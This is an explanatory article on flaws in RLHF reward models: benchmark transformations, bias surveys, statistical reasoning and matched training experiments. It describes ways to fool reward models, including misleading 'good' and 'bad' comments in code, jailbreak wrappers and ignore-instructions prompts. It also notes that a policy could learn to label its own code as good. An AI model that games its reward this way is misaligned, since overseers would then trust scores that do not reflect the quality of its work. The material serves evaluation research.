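The format swap is one of 28 transformations that reWordBench applies to items from the original RewardBench. Some use templates that preserve meaning, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases and speech recognition errors. The rest target coding, mathematics or safety. Many of the transformations preserve meaning, while others preserve only which response should win. Wu and colleagues tested seven explicit reward models and three generative judges from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024.

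The table gives the largest fall in accuracy that any of the ten models suffered under some of the harsher transformations.

| Transformation | Model with the largest fall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A comment "bad" after each line of correct code and "good" after each line of incorrect code | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 96% to 10% |
| A jailbreak prompt wrapped around a harmful request that the model should prefer to see refused | Self-taught-evaluator-70B | 91% to 8% |
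| The incorrect code pasted after the correct code, where it never runs, and vice versa | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93% to 15% |
| The prompt encoded by shifting each letter two places | GRM-Llama3-8B | 92% to 19% |
| The preferred response placed before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 87% to 44% |

The misleading comments are the most informative case. All ten models lost accuracy, and eight fell below 50%. Wu and colleagues also ran a control in which every line of both responses had the comment "bad". With this control, no model lost more than 20 points, and several lost nothing. So the models seem to have treated the label as evidence about the code, and the mere presence of comments wasn't the main problem. A policy trained against such a reward model could learn to label its own code as good.

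Other failures are specific to particular models. The jailbreak prompt that reduced Self-taught-evaluator-70B to 8% lowered Skywork-Critic-70B, another generative judge of the same size, only from 92% to 89%. The letter-shifting test is harder to interpret because a fall in accuracy may reflect an inability to decode the prompt rather than a bias. The instructions in Wu and colleagues' printed example also wrongly describe the two-place shift as a shift of 13.

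QRM-Llama3.1-8B often became more accurate after a transformation. Its accuracy rose from 71% to 83% when Wu and colleagues appended phrases such as "and true is true", and from 70% to 91% when they added the comment "bad" to every line of code. It started well below most of the other models, so its original score may have understated its ability. After 18 of the 28 transformations, the explicit reward model that had been the most accurate beforehand no longer ranked first.

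Paraphrasing had smaller effects than the template-based edits, but it's closer to ordinary use. It lowered Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 91% to 75%. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues warn that they aren't strictly guaranteed to keep the original meaning, although they looked reasonable in a small manual check. Some of the 16-point drop may therefore come from paraphrases that weakened the better response or improved the worse one. People could estimate how much by judging a sample of the paraphrased pairs without seeing the originals. The template-based edits don't have this problem, so their results are easier to trust.

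### Searching for flaws nobody has named

All of these tests start from a suspected flaw. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) instead trains a language model to propose explanations for a reward model's choices. The language model reads two responses and their ranking, then describes behaviours that might have raised the higher score, such as repeating details from the user's message. A second language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes in full if adding the behaviour raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward.

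For three target reward models, between 38% and 48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed in both directions. If the edits moved rewards up or down at random, about 25% would pass, so the proposals carry information, but more than half of them fail. The test also has the problem that double rewriting addresses. It compares edited responses with unedited originals, so a behaviour could pass because the editing model improved the weaker response in some other way and damaged the stronger one.

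To look for biases, He and colleagues applied the method to 50 response pairs scored by a model called RM-Mistral-7B. After filtering and grouping the explanations, they had six candidates:

- padding that repeats the same content
- polished or technical wording
- restating the user's context
- mentioning adjacent topics that the user didn't raise
- more assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

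A test of "confidence" could easily miss the last two, because one makes a response sound more certain and the other adds a caveat. Ravuru and Srivastava's method could not have found a pattern like polished wording, since no short program detects it reliably. The drawback of open-ended descriptions is that the results depend on how well a language model can add the described patterns to a response or remove them.

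A flaw found by searching through many candidates needs to be confirmed on fresh data, because some candidates will pass by chance. If researchers test 200 behaviours that have no real effect, about ten will still be significant at the 5% level. Real effects found this way also tend to look larger than they are, because an effect is more likely to pass when the sample exaggerates it. Researchers can guard against both problems by writing down the behaviour and the direction and size of the effect they expect, then testing it on new prompts, preferably with a different model doing the edits.

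Ravuru and Srivastava test each pattern on held-out data as part of their search. This guards against chance findings but not against quirks of the dataset, because the held-out data comes from the same source. RewardExplainer's six candidates come from 50 pairs and one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. If they hold up on new pairs, they will support claims about that model, but claims about reward models in general would require testing many others.

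## Surveying published reward models, and how many are enough

After testing several reward models, we still have to ask how far the results extend to untested ones. Fein and colleagues tested the same five reward models for five of the recurring flaws, which involve length, hedging, answer position, agreement with the user, and the style of particular models. Some of their results are very consistent, but five models support weaker conclusions than one might expect.

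Three of the models, Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, have the same training pipeline but different base models. AllenAI-Llama-8B has the same kind of base model as Skywork-Llama-8B but different training. The fifth, the older DeBERTa model, scored only 26.4% on RewardBench 2, while the other four scored between 69.8% and 89.4%.

Most of the tests used four sets of multiple-choice questions: GSM8K-MC (school mathematics), MMLU (57 academic subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers) and 18 tasks from BigBench (a varied collection). Fein and colleagues chose these because current reward models do reasonably well on them but are not close to perfect.

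### Length, hedging and answer position

Fein and colleagues measured length bias using school mathematics problems. They had a language model attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. The same language model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias would rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether it saw the original or the expanded version.

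| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model did no better than guessing on the concise solutions, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for long answers rather than an ability to recognise correct ones. The four newer models penalised verbosity. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for longer responses, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Length therefore affected the scores of all five models on this test, but only the DeBERTa model favoured long answers.

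The direction of the length effect also depends on the task. When the models scored 64 candidate responses to each of 512 open-ended requests, all three Skywork models tended to give slightly higher rewards to longer ones, with average correlations between reward and length of 0.07 to 0.13. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. Longer responses to open-ended requests may simply be better. On mathematics problems with 64 candidates each, the correlations for the four newer models were all within 0.03 of zero. The penalty may therefore apply mainly to solutions stretched to nearly three times their normal length. The rewriting may also have made some solutions worse in ways other than length.

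The hedging test compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Hedging only the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The DeBERTa model lost 9.4 points and the others between 22.6 and 30.6. On mathematics, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ranked the hedged correct answer above the unhedged wrong one only 25.4% of the time.

Some preference for direct answers is reasonable, since a correct answer is more useful without a needless caveat. But hedging should raise a wrong answer's score, because it warns the reader, and it rarely did. On mathematics, the four newer models scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 0.7% to 5.6% of the time. The one exception in the 20 combinations of model and benchmark was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time, compared with 5.6%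 on mathematics.

This test used a single hedging phrase, but the reward models also did poorly on a related test with different wording. Fein and colleagues added a low, medium or high confidence label to each correct answer and recorded which label earned the highest reward. A good reward model would give the highest reward to high confidence on questions it could answer and to low confidence on the others. The rank correlation between the top-scoring label and the model's own correctness was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B and lower for the other four, and was almost zero for the DeBERTa model.

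Fein and colleagues tested the effect of answer position by putting the correct option in positions A to D in turn and measuring accuracy at each. They report deviations of 2% to 28% across positions, although the smallest in their detailed results is 0.8 points, for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU. The largest is 27.7 points, for the DeBERTa model on mathematics. In a second version, where the prompt listed the options in an ordinary sentence, the DeBERTa model did better when the correct option came last, and the other four models generally did better when it came first.

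Position bias varies greatly between benchmarks, even for the same model. In the sentence version, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24.3 points between first and last position on mathematics but by 0.0 points on BigBench. A survey that used only BigBench would have counted this model as an exception.

### The style of particular models

No simple edit adds one language model's style to a response, so Fein and colleagues measured style with a correlation. They took 4,800 responses to real user requests and computed how probable each response was under ten open chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For a chat model $m$, the measure is

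$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x), \qquad s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\ln P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

Dividing by the number of bytes prevents long responses from looking improbable because of their length. Subtracting the median of the other nine models removes what makes a response probable under all of them. A high value therefore means the response is unusually typical of model $m$. Fein and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between this value and the reward.

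The correlations were weak, with an average size of 0.08 to 0.12 for each reward model, or about 1% of the variation in how the responses ranked. They were much stronger for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All five reward models gave higher scores to responses typical of that chat model, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. For other styles, the correlations differed between reward models. Responses typical of Llama-2-7b-chat scored lower with Skywork-Llama-8B (−0.21) and higher with the DeBERTa model (0.16).

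This is weaker evidence than the other tests provide, because quality isn't held constant. If responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tend to be better, a reward model whose scores don't depend on style would produce the same correlation. The results do count against the idea that each reward model favours the style of its own base model. Skywork-Qwen-8B's scores correlated more strongly with the style of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.17) than with that of Qwen3-8B (0.06).

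### Comparing pairs of models on sycophancy

The table shows how often each reward model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion on each benchmark. As before, it counts only questions the model got right without the suggestion.

| Reward model | Mathematics | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% | 21.9% | 19.5% | 36.5% | 0.24 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 30.5% | 0.31 |
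| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6% | 34.6% | 33.6% | 54.5% | 0.43 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% | 0.58 |
| DeBERTa | 86.9% | 55.3% | 58.4% | 68.7% | 0.63 |

The most informative comparisons in the table are between models that have something in common. Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B have the same kind of base model but different training, and their overall rates are 0.31 and 0.58. AllenAI-Llama-8B has the higher rate on every benchmark, by 15 to 26 points, so the base model alone doesn't determine how sycophantic a reward model is. AllenAI-Llama-8B also agreed with correct suggestions 99.6% of the time, against 89.3% for Skywork-Llama-8B, which suggests it follows the user more readily whether the user is right or wrong.

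Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B have the same training pipeline but different sizes, and their rates are 0.24 and 0.43. The smaller model is again worse on every benchmark, by 13 to 34 points. Skywork-Llama-8B has the same pipeline as Skywork-Qwen-8B and a similar size, but a different base model. It is more sycophantic than Skywork-Qwen-8B on mathematics and MMLU and less so on PlausibleQA and BigBench. A researcher who tested only mathematics would have found a gap of 26 points and might have attributed it to the base model.

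These comparisons suggest causes but can't establish them, because the survey has only one model of each kind. AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B come from different developers, so their preference data, training settings and length of training could all differ. Rates can also vary by chance. If Skywork's developers retrained the same model with the examples in a different random order, its rate might change by one point or by 20. If it could change by 20, a 27-point gap between two training recipes would be weak evidence that the recipes matter. Researchers would need several training runs of each kind to measure this variation.

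### How many models are enough

Suppose that a share $q$ of the reward models in some population lacks a flaw. If researchers test $n$ models chosen at random, the chance that every one of them has the flaw is $(1-q)^n$. The largest value of $q$ for which this chance is still at least 5% is the 95% upper bound on the share without the flaw:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Models tested, all with the flaw | Upper bound on the share without it |
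|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If five independent models all have a flaw, nearly half of the population could still lack it, at 95% confidence. Five is the smallest sample that can support the claim that most reward models have the flaw, because with four the upper bound on the share without it is 53%. Showing that all of them have it would require testing the whole population. A claim about most models can survive an exception: if one of 27 tested models lacks the flaw, the upper bound rises only from 10.5% to 16.4%.

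The formula requires a clearly defined population. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023) makes the same point about medical studies, which have to specify who counts as a patient before applying their results to patients in general. Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored 27 public models, including some chatbots trained on preferences. The models ranged in quality from below chance to the top of the leaderboard. That range is sensible for studying how bias relates to quality, but the weak models don't count toward a claim about competent reward models, so $n$ for that claim is smaller than 27.

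The formula also requires independent models, and published reward models often share base models or training data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* gives one reason to expect relatives to share flaws. Testing a second reward model with the same base model therefore adds less information than testing an unrelated one. A standard correction from survey statistics gives the number of independent models that would be equally informative. For $n$ models in families of $m$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between members of the same family:

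$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For 27 models in three families of nine, with an assumed correlation of 0.5, the effective number is $27/(1 + 8 \times 0.5) = 5.4$, and the upper bound rises from 10.5% to about 43%. The effective number depends heavily on the assumed correlation, falling from 10.4 at a correlation of 0.2 to 3.6 at 0.8. The correction was designed for averages, so combining it with the bound is an approximation.

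Adding more models from the same families helps very little. At a correlation of 0.5, three families can never count as more than six independent models, however many members are tested. If the 27 models came from nine families of three instead, they would count as 13.5, and the bound would fall to about 20%. Researchers with a limited budget should therefore look for reward models whose base models and training data differ from those already tested before adding another one built on Llama.

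The correction weakens the conclusions that Fein and colleagues' survey can support. If the three Skywork models have a correlation of 0.5 with one another and the other two models are independent, the five count as about 3.1. Even if all five share a flaw, the upper bound is then 62%, too high to support a claim about most reward models.

Shared lineage also makes trends across models less certain. For the 24 models with published scores on the original RewardBench, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that higher-scoring models avoided stereotypes about race and religion more (rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.52) but stereotypes about gender less (−0.37). Even with 24 independent models, a correlation must be above about 0.40 or below about −0.40 to be significant at the 5% level. The gender result could therefore be due to chance, and so could the other two if the 24 related models are equivalent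 to far fewer independent ones.

### Models and prompts are both samples

Fein and colleagues give their overall sycophancy rates with 95% margins of 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. These margins are small because the benchmarks contain thousands of questions. They estimate how much each model's rate might change with different questions of the same kind, but not how much the results might change with different reward models.

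The psychologist Herbert Clark named this kind of mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his example. Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks a few of each, tests many people and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results may be repeatable with new participants, because each experimenter happened to choose easy words of one kind. Neither result applies to nouns and verbs in general, because the experimenters treated the people, but not the words, as a sample.

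Statisticians call a factor fixed if researchers want conclusions only about the particular items they tested, and random if those items stand for a larger population. Ball and colleagues showed the problem with confusing the two by asking GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in a list. With lists of 15 items, a small rewording of the question raised accuracy from 61.2% to 88.6%. Each figure came from 500 trials, for which the usual margin of error is about 4 points or less. They conclude that this margin is only a lower bound on the uncertainty when other sources of variation, such as wording, could matter.

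The same problem affects surveys of reward models. Averaging the five sycophancy rates gives 44%. The margin of error is about 0.3 points if we treat only the questions as a sample, but about 21 points if we also treat the five models as a random sample of reward models. In the second case, the average for all reward models could be anywhere from 23% to 65%. More questions would hardly narrow that range, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between models. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 50 independent models, assuming they vary as much as these five.

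A mixed-effects model, which is a regression that includes both fixed and random factors, can treat models and questions as samples at the same time. For a survey of reward models, it could take this form:

$$\ln \frac{P_{ij}}{1 - P_{ij}} = \mu + f_{\text{family}(i)} + m_i + q_j$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that reward model $i$ shows the flaw on question $j$, and $\mu$ is the overall level. The other terms are random effects: $f$ for the model's family, $m_i$ for the model's difference from its family, and $q_j$ for the question. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) uses a similar regression to analyse what language models know about the world, with random effects for models and test items but none for families.

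The family term lets researchers estimate the correlation between related models instead of assuming it. If $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance between families and $\sigma_m^2$ the variance between models within a family, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

The assumed value of 0.5 therefore means that families differ from each other as much as models differ within a family. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses a similar approach for language model benchmarks, with a random effect for whoever contributed each model. Estimating $\sigma_f^2$ reliably requires many families, and three are far too few.

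Other terms can represent flaws that depend on the benchmark, like the position bias that Skywork-Llama-8B has on mathematics but not on BigBench. *DEPART* (2026), a study of seven language models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, includes a random effect for each pairing of model with benchmark, model with language, and benchmark with language. It leaves out an effect for each combination of all three because, with only one result per combination, the regression can't separate that effect from noise. Fein and colleagues' survey has the same limitation for training and base models.

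Treating the models as fixed is still right for questions about particular models, such as which of five reward models is the least sycophantic. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, sets out a method for this. It corrects for two common mistakes:

- Comparing many pairs without adjustment. In a simulation of four equally good models, testing all six pairs produced at least one false difference in 19% of runs. With real scores from six language models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and only three afterwards.
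- Ignoring groups of related questions. When questions on the same topic tend to succeed or fail together, the usual standard error is too small. The correct one was about 1.4 to 2.1 times as large in a second simulation. MMLU's 57 subjects and BigBench's 18 tasks are groups of this kind.

Mixed-effects software can also fail without an obvious warning. In an early version of the second simulation, Mandujano Reyes fitted a regression to weakly grouped data, and it estimated the variation between groups as exactly zero. In a survey of reward models, a similar failure would make related models look independent.

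### Showing that a flaw is absent

To identify an exception, researchers need to show that a model lacks the flaw. Failing to find a significant bias doesn't show this. Suppose a reward model scores the longer response higher in 50 of 100 counterfactual pairs. The longer response's true win rate could still be anywhere from about 40% to 60%, and 60% would be a real length bias.

An equivalence test assumes that a flaw is present until the data show otherwise. Researchers first choose a margin within which a bias would be too small to matter, such as a win rate between 45% and 55%. They treat the flaw as absent only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin, which amounts to a separate test at the 5% level against each limit. At a win rate of 50%, the interval runs from about 42% to 58% with 100 pairs, which is inconclusive, and from about 47% to 53% with 1,000 pairs, which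 is narrow enough to treat the flaw as absent. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a published plan for a study of language models, requires a registered test of this kind before any claim of equivalence. Registering the test in advance stops researchers from widening the margin after they see the results.

Fein and colleagues used a one-sided version to show that removing certain internal directions from their reward models, to reduce bias, had not lowered general accuracy by more than 5 points. They chose 5 points because that was the spread among the top five models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst, and the test ruled out a loss of 5 points. The same method would work for a flaw, but a 5-point margin would be too wide for some flaws. For example, a 4-point hedging penalty would count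 as no penalty.

Searching many models also raises the risk of finding a false exception. Suppose 27 reward models all have a bias exactly at the edge of the margin. Each has a 5% chance of passing the test, so if the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 75%. Researchers who find an exception in a large survey should retest that model on new prompts before announcing that the flaw isn't general.

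### Failures that did not transfer

Tests of known flaws may make reward models look more alike than they are, because researchers know about these flaws from having seen them in several models. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead searched each of three highly ranked reward models for bad responses that it scored highly. They found a different weakness in each:

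- Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt.
- Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward accepted nonsense in the middle of a long text.
- Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave surprisingly high scores to responses without punctuation.

When Bukharin and colleagues tried the bad responses on the other reward models, they found weak transfer for the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models, even though NVIDIA developed both.

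The design of the search explains part of this. To avoid responses that were actually good, it favoured ones that a second reward model scored low. The searches on the Skywork and 340B Nemotron models used the 70B Nemotron model as the second model, so they were less likely to find failures that the 70B model also scored high. The search on the 70B model used a different second model, so the lack of transfer from the 70B model to the 340B one is better evidence that their weaknesses differ.

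These results fit with Fein and colleagues' survey if the claims are specific enough. All three models had a serious weakness that a search could find, which supports the broad claim that strong reward models can be fooled, although with three models, even independent ones, the upper bound on the share without such a weakness is 63%. The narrower claim that strong reward models reward missing punctuation would be wrong for the 70B model, at least for the responses in this study.

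### The missing reward models

Large laboratories rarely let outsiders test the reward models they use to train their chatbots. Surveys therefore sample from published reward models, and the bounds above apply only to those. Testing 299 published models instead of 27 would not narrow the uncertainty about unpublished ones, because those had no chance of being sampled.

It is unclear whether findings about published reward models carry over to those inside the laboratories, which could have different preference data or much larger base models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that results from GPT-4 do not automatically apply to LLaMA or Claude, because differences in architecture and training can make similar-looking models behave differently. In Fein and colleagues' survey, the larger of two related models was less sycophantic, and differently trained models with the same kind of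 base model had very different rates of sycophancy, so it is risky to guess the rate for an unseen model.

Closed models also limit tests of published reward models. Fein and colleagues think it plausible that reward models respond to the styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots, whose responses appear in common preference datasets. They couldn't check this because their style measure requires the probability that a chatbot assigns to a text, which they couldn't access for these chatbots.

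Testing a finished chatbot is a poor substitute for testing its reward model. Fein and colleagues note that the starting policy, the training algorithm and the sampling method may all affect how biases spread. A chatbot could have become sycophantic before reinforcement learning, and one that corrects its users could have been trained with a sycophantic reward model if other training offset the effect. A laboratory could provide much better evidence without releasing its reward model, by using it to score a public set of counterfactual pairs and publishing the win rates. Outside researchers would still need a way to confirm that the laboratory had tested the reward model it actually uses.

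## Changing the architecture while holding the data fixed

A survey like that of Fein and colleagues can show that two reward models differ, but seldom why. Matched training can show why, because researchers train several reward models themselves, changing one factor and keeping everything else the same.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose researchers train four reward models, one for each combination of two base models and two preference datasets. The table uses invented numbers to show how often each reward model agrees with a user's wrong answer.

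| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 40% | 20% |
| Base model B | 42% | 22% |

Switching from dataset 1 to dataset 2 lowers the rate by 20 points with either base model, while switching the base model changes it by only 2 points, so the data explain nearly all of the variation. A survey might include only base model A on dataset 1, with a rate of 40%, and base model B on dataset 2, with a rate of 22%, because developers released only those two. Nobody could then tell whether the base model or the data caused the difference.

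Now suppose the rate for base model B on dataset 2 is 41% instead of 22%. Dataset 2 still lowers the rate by 20 points for A, but by only 1 point for B. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the effect of one factor depends on another. The dataset's average effect is 10.5 points, which is far from its effect on either model. Researchers who had tried dataset 2 only on A would have reported a fix that doesn't work on B.

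Each combination also needs several training runs with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples. Suppose rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a 2-point gap between base models could easily be due to chance. The 19-point interaction combines four runs, which gives it a standard deviation of 10 points and leaves it just short of significance at the 5% level. With three seeds per combination, the standard deviation falls to 5.8 points and the interaction is clearly significant.

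"Architecture" here covers both the base model and the way a reward model gets a score from it. Researchers have run matched experiments on each.

### Values inherited from the base model

The work on base models started with *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed ten highly ranked reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma) as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favored variations of "Freedom".

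*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up by the same researchers and two others, reports that the base model explained 27% of the variance in token-rank differences between reward models in the earlier study. That is a lot for one factor, but it leaves 73% for everything else, including the preference data, the training method and chance.

In the follow-up, the team compared the same ten models on two dimensions that psychologists use to describe values: agency (individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, with words such as "love" and "family"). The reward models scored words from a validated list as replies to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked, in various wordings, for the best thing in the world, and half asked for the worst.

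When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The reversal is good evidence that the scores reflect something like values, since a model that just favoured the word "love" would rank it highly for both prompts. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. With two bell curves that far apart, a random draw from the higher one beats one from the lower about 61% of the time.

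These preferences are relative. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words in the top ten, so it would be wrong to say that they value freedom above love in general.

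The team also tested five moral dimensions, with less consistent results. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on the negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst, so those differences may have little to do with values.

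As is common in surveys, this part of the study doesn't control for model size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion, so some of the difference between the two groups could come from size.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If reward models inherit these leanings, the language models they started from should have them too. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the team ranked 82 nouns from their shared vocabulary by the probability that each model gave them as a reply, and found the same split between agency and communion. The split appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so it was present before any fine-tuning.

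They then compared the two language models across the whole shared vocabulary. The log-ratio formula for implicit reward models can also describe how one language model differs from another. The raw log-ratio gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the team weighted it by the average probability. If $p$ is a token's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama, the score is

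$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

A word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 scores $0.3 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.48$. A junk token with probabilities of $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-9}$ has a much larger log-ratio but scores almost zero. To validate the measure, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience". All ten words ranked in the measure's top ten when the prompt format matched the training format.

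In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. The team repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all of them. The gap generally grew with the size of either model. All 21 comparisons used the same prompt and tested language models rather than reward models, but they give no reason to expect that larger base models would remove the difference.

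### Training on the same preferences

For the matched experiment, the team trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. They used two datasets with no overlap: Skywork, with about 77,000 preference pairs, and Unified Feedback, from which they took samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs.

On the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start of training, then narrowed. The Gemma-based model raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "accuracy". The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

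The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data mattered. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models. In this experiment, the base model had a more lasting effect than the source of the data, which is the reverse of the first invented table above.

The figure of 100,000 pairs doesn't apply to every base model. Reward models trained from Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. The Qwen-based model's gap with the others did not narrow at all on the Skywork data, and it remained even after training on about 100,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. More data might close the gap, but these runs don't show how much more it would take.

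GRMs, a published series of reward models, still have a large gap between their Llama-based and Gemma-based versions after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training includes an extra term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings. Because the training method differs from the team's own, the comparison can't show whether the extra term is responsible for the gap.

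Three features of the design limit what the matched runs can establish:

- The team fixed the random seeds and reports one model for each combination of base model, dataset and amount of data. Other researchers can reproduce the runs, but the results don't show how much the gap would vary between seeds.
- They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Full training might remove more of the base model's influence.
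- Llama and Gemma differ in size, pretraining text, vocabulary and instruction training. The experiment shows that the base model matters, but not which of these differences is responsible.

Using one-word answers also limits what the test can show. They make it possible to test every token, but few real prompts call for them, and preference datasets consist mostly of much longer responses. Thousands of comparisons between recipes or computer programs may contain almost no evidence about whether "love" should outrank "freedom". If so, training may do little to change the base model's leaning, and the effect could be smaller on questions that the data do cover. Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring replies of several tokens and found patterns similar to those for single tokens, which is somewhat reassuring. They also found that reward models score common tokens too highly, so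 a word's score partly reflects how often people use it.

The evidence supports the claim that what a reward model favours depends on its base model. It doesn't show that fitting scores to comparisons produces any particular value, and the Llama and Gemma runs count against that idea because more comparisons reduced the gap.

### Changing only how the model computes its score

A cleaner comparison uses the same base model throughout. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, using the same preference pairs and loss. The only difference was whether the score came from an added head or from the language model's log-probabilities.

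In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the language model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. After training, both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models still got 100% right, but the implicit models got about 2%. Guessing would have given 50%, so training on the original wording had made the implicit models prefer disagreement in the paraphrases.

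The explanation lies in what training changes. After one training step on a pair, an explicit reward model's score for some new response changes in proportion to

$$\big\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{+} - h_{-} \big\rangle$$

where $h$ is the hidden representation of a prompt and response, and $h_{+}$ and $h_{-}$ belong to the preferred and rejected responses. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in a similar direction. A paraphrase of the preferred response usually has a similar representation, so its score rises as well, even if it shares no words with the original.

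An implicit reward model's score depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and these must add up to 1. Here is an invented example with one-word responses, in which "Yes" is preferred to "No":

| Response | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Sure | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Nope | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The implicit score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. The probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" have both halved, so the reward model scores them equally, even though only "Sure" agrees. Razin and colleagues prove that if responses are one word long and training leaves the hidden representations unchanged, the implicit model's accuracy on words absent from the training data stays at exactly 50%. They also show that with longer responses, raising the score of a preferred response can lower the scores of its paraphrases,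 as happened in the experiment.

They also trained both kinds of model on two ordinary datasets. The table gives average accuracies for six base models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and three random seeds.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | General chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same, with responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
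| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
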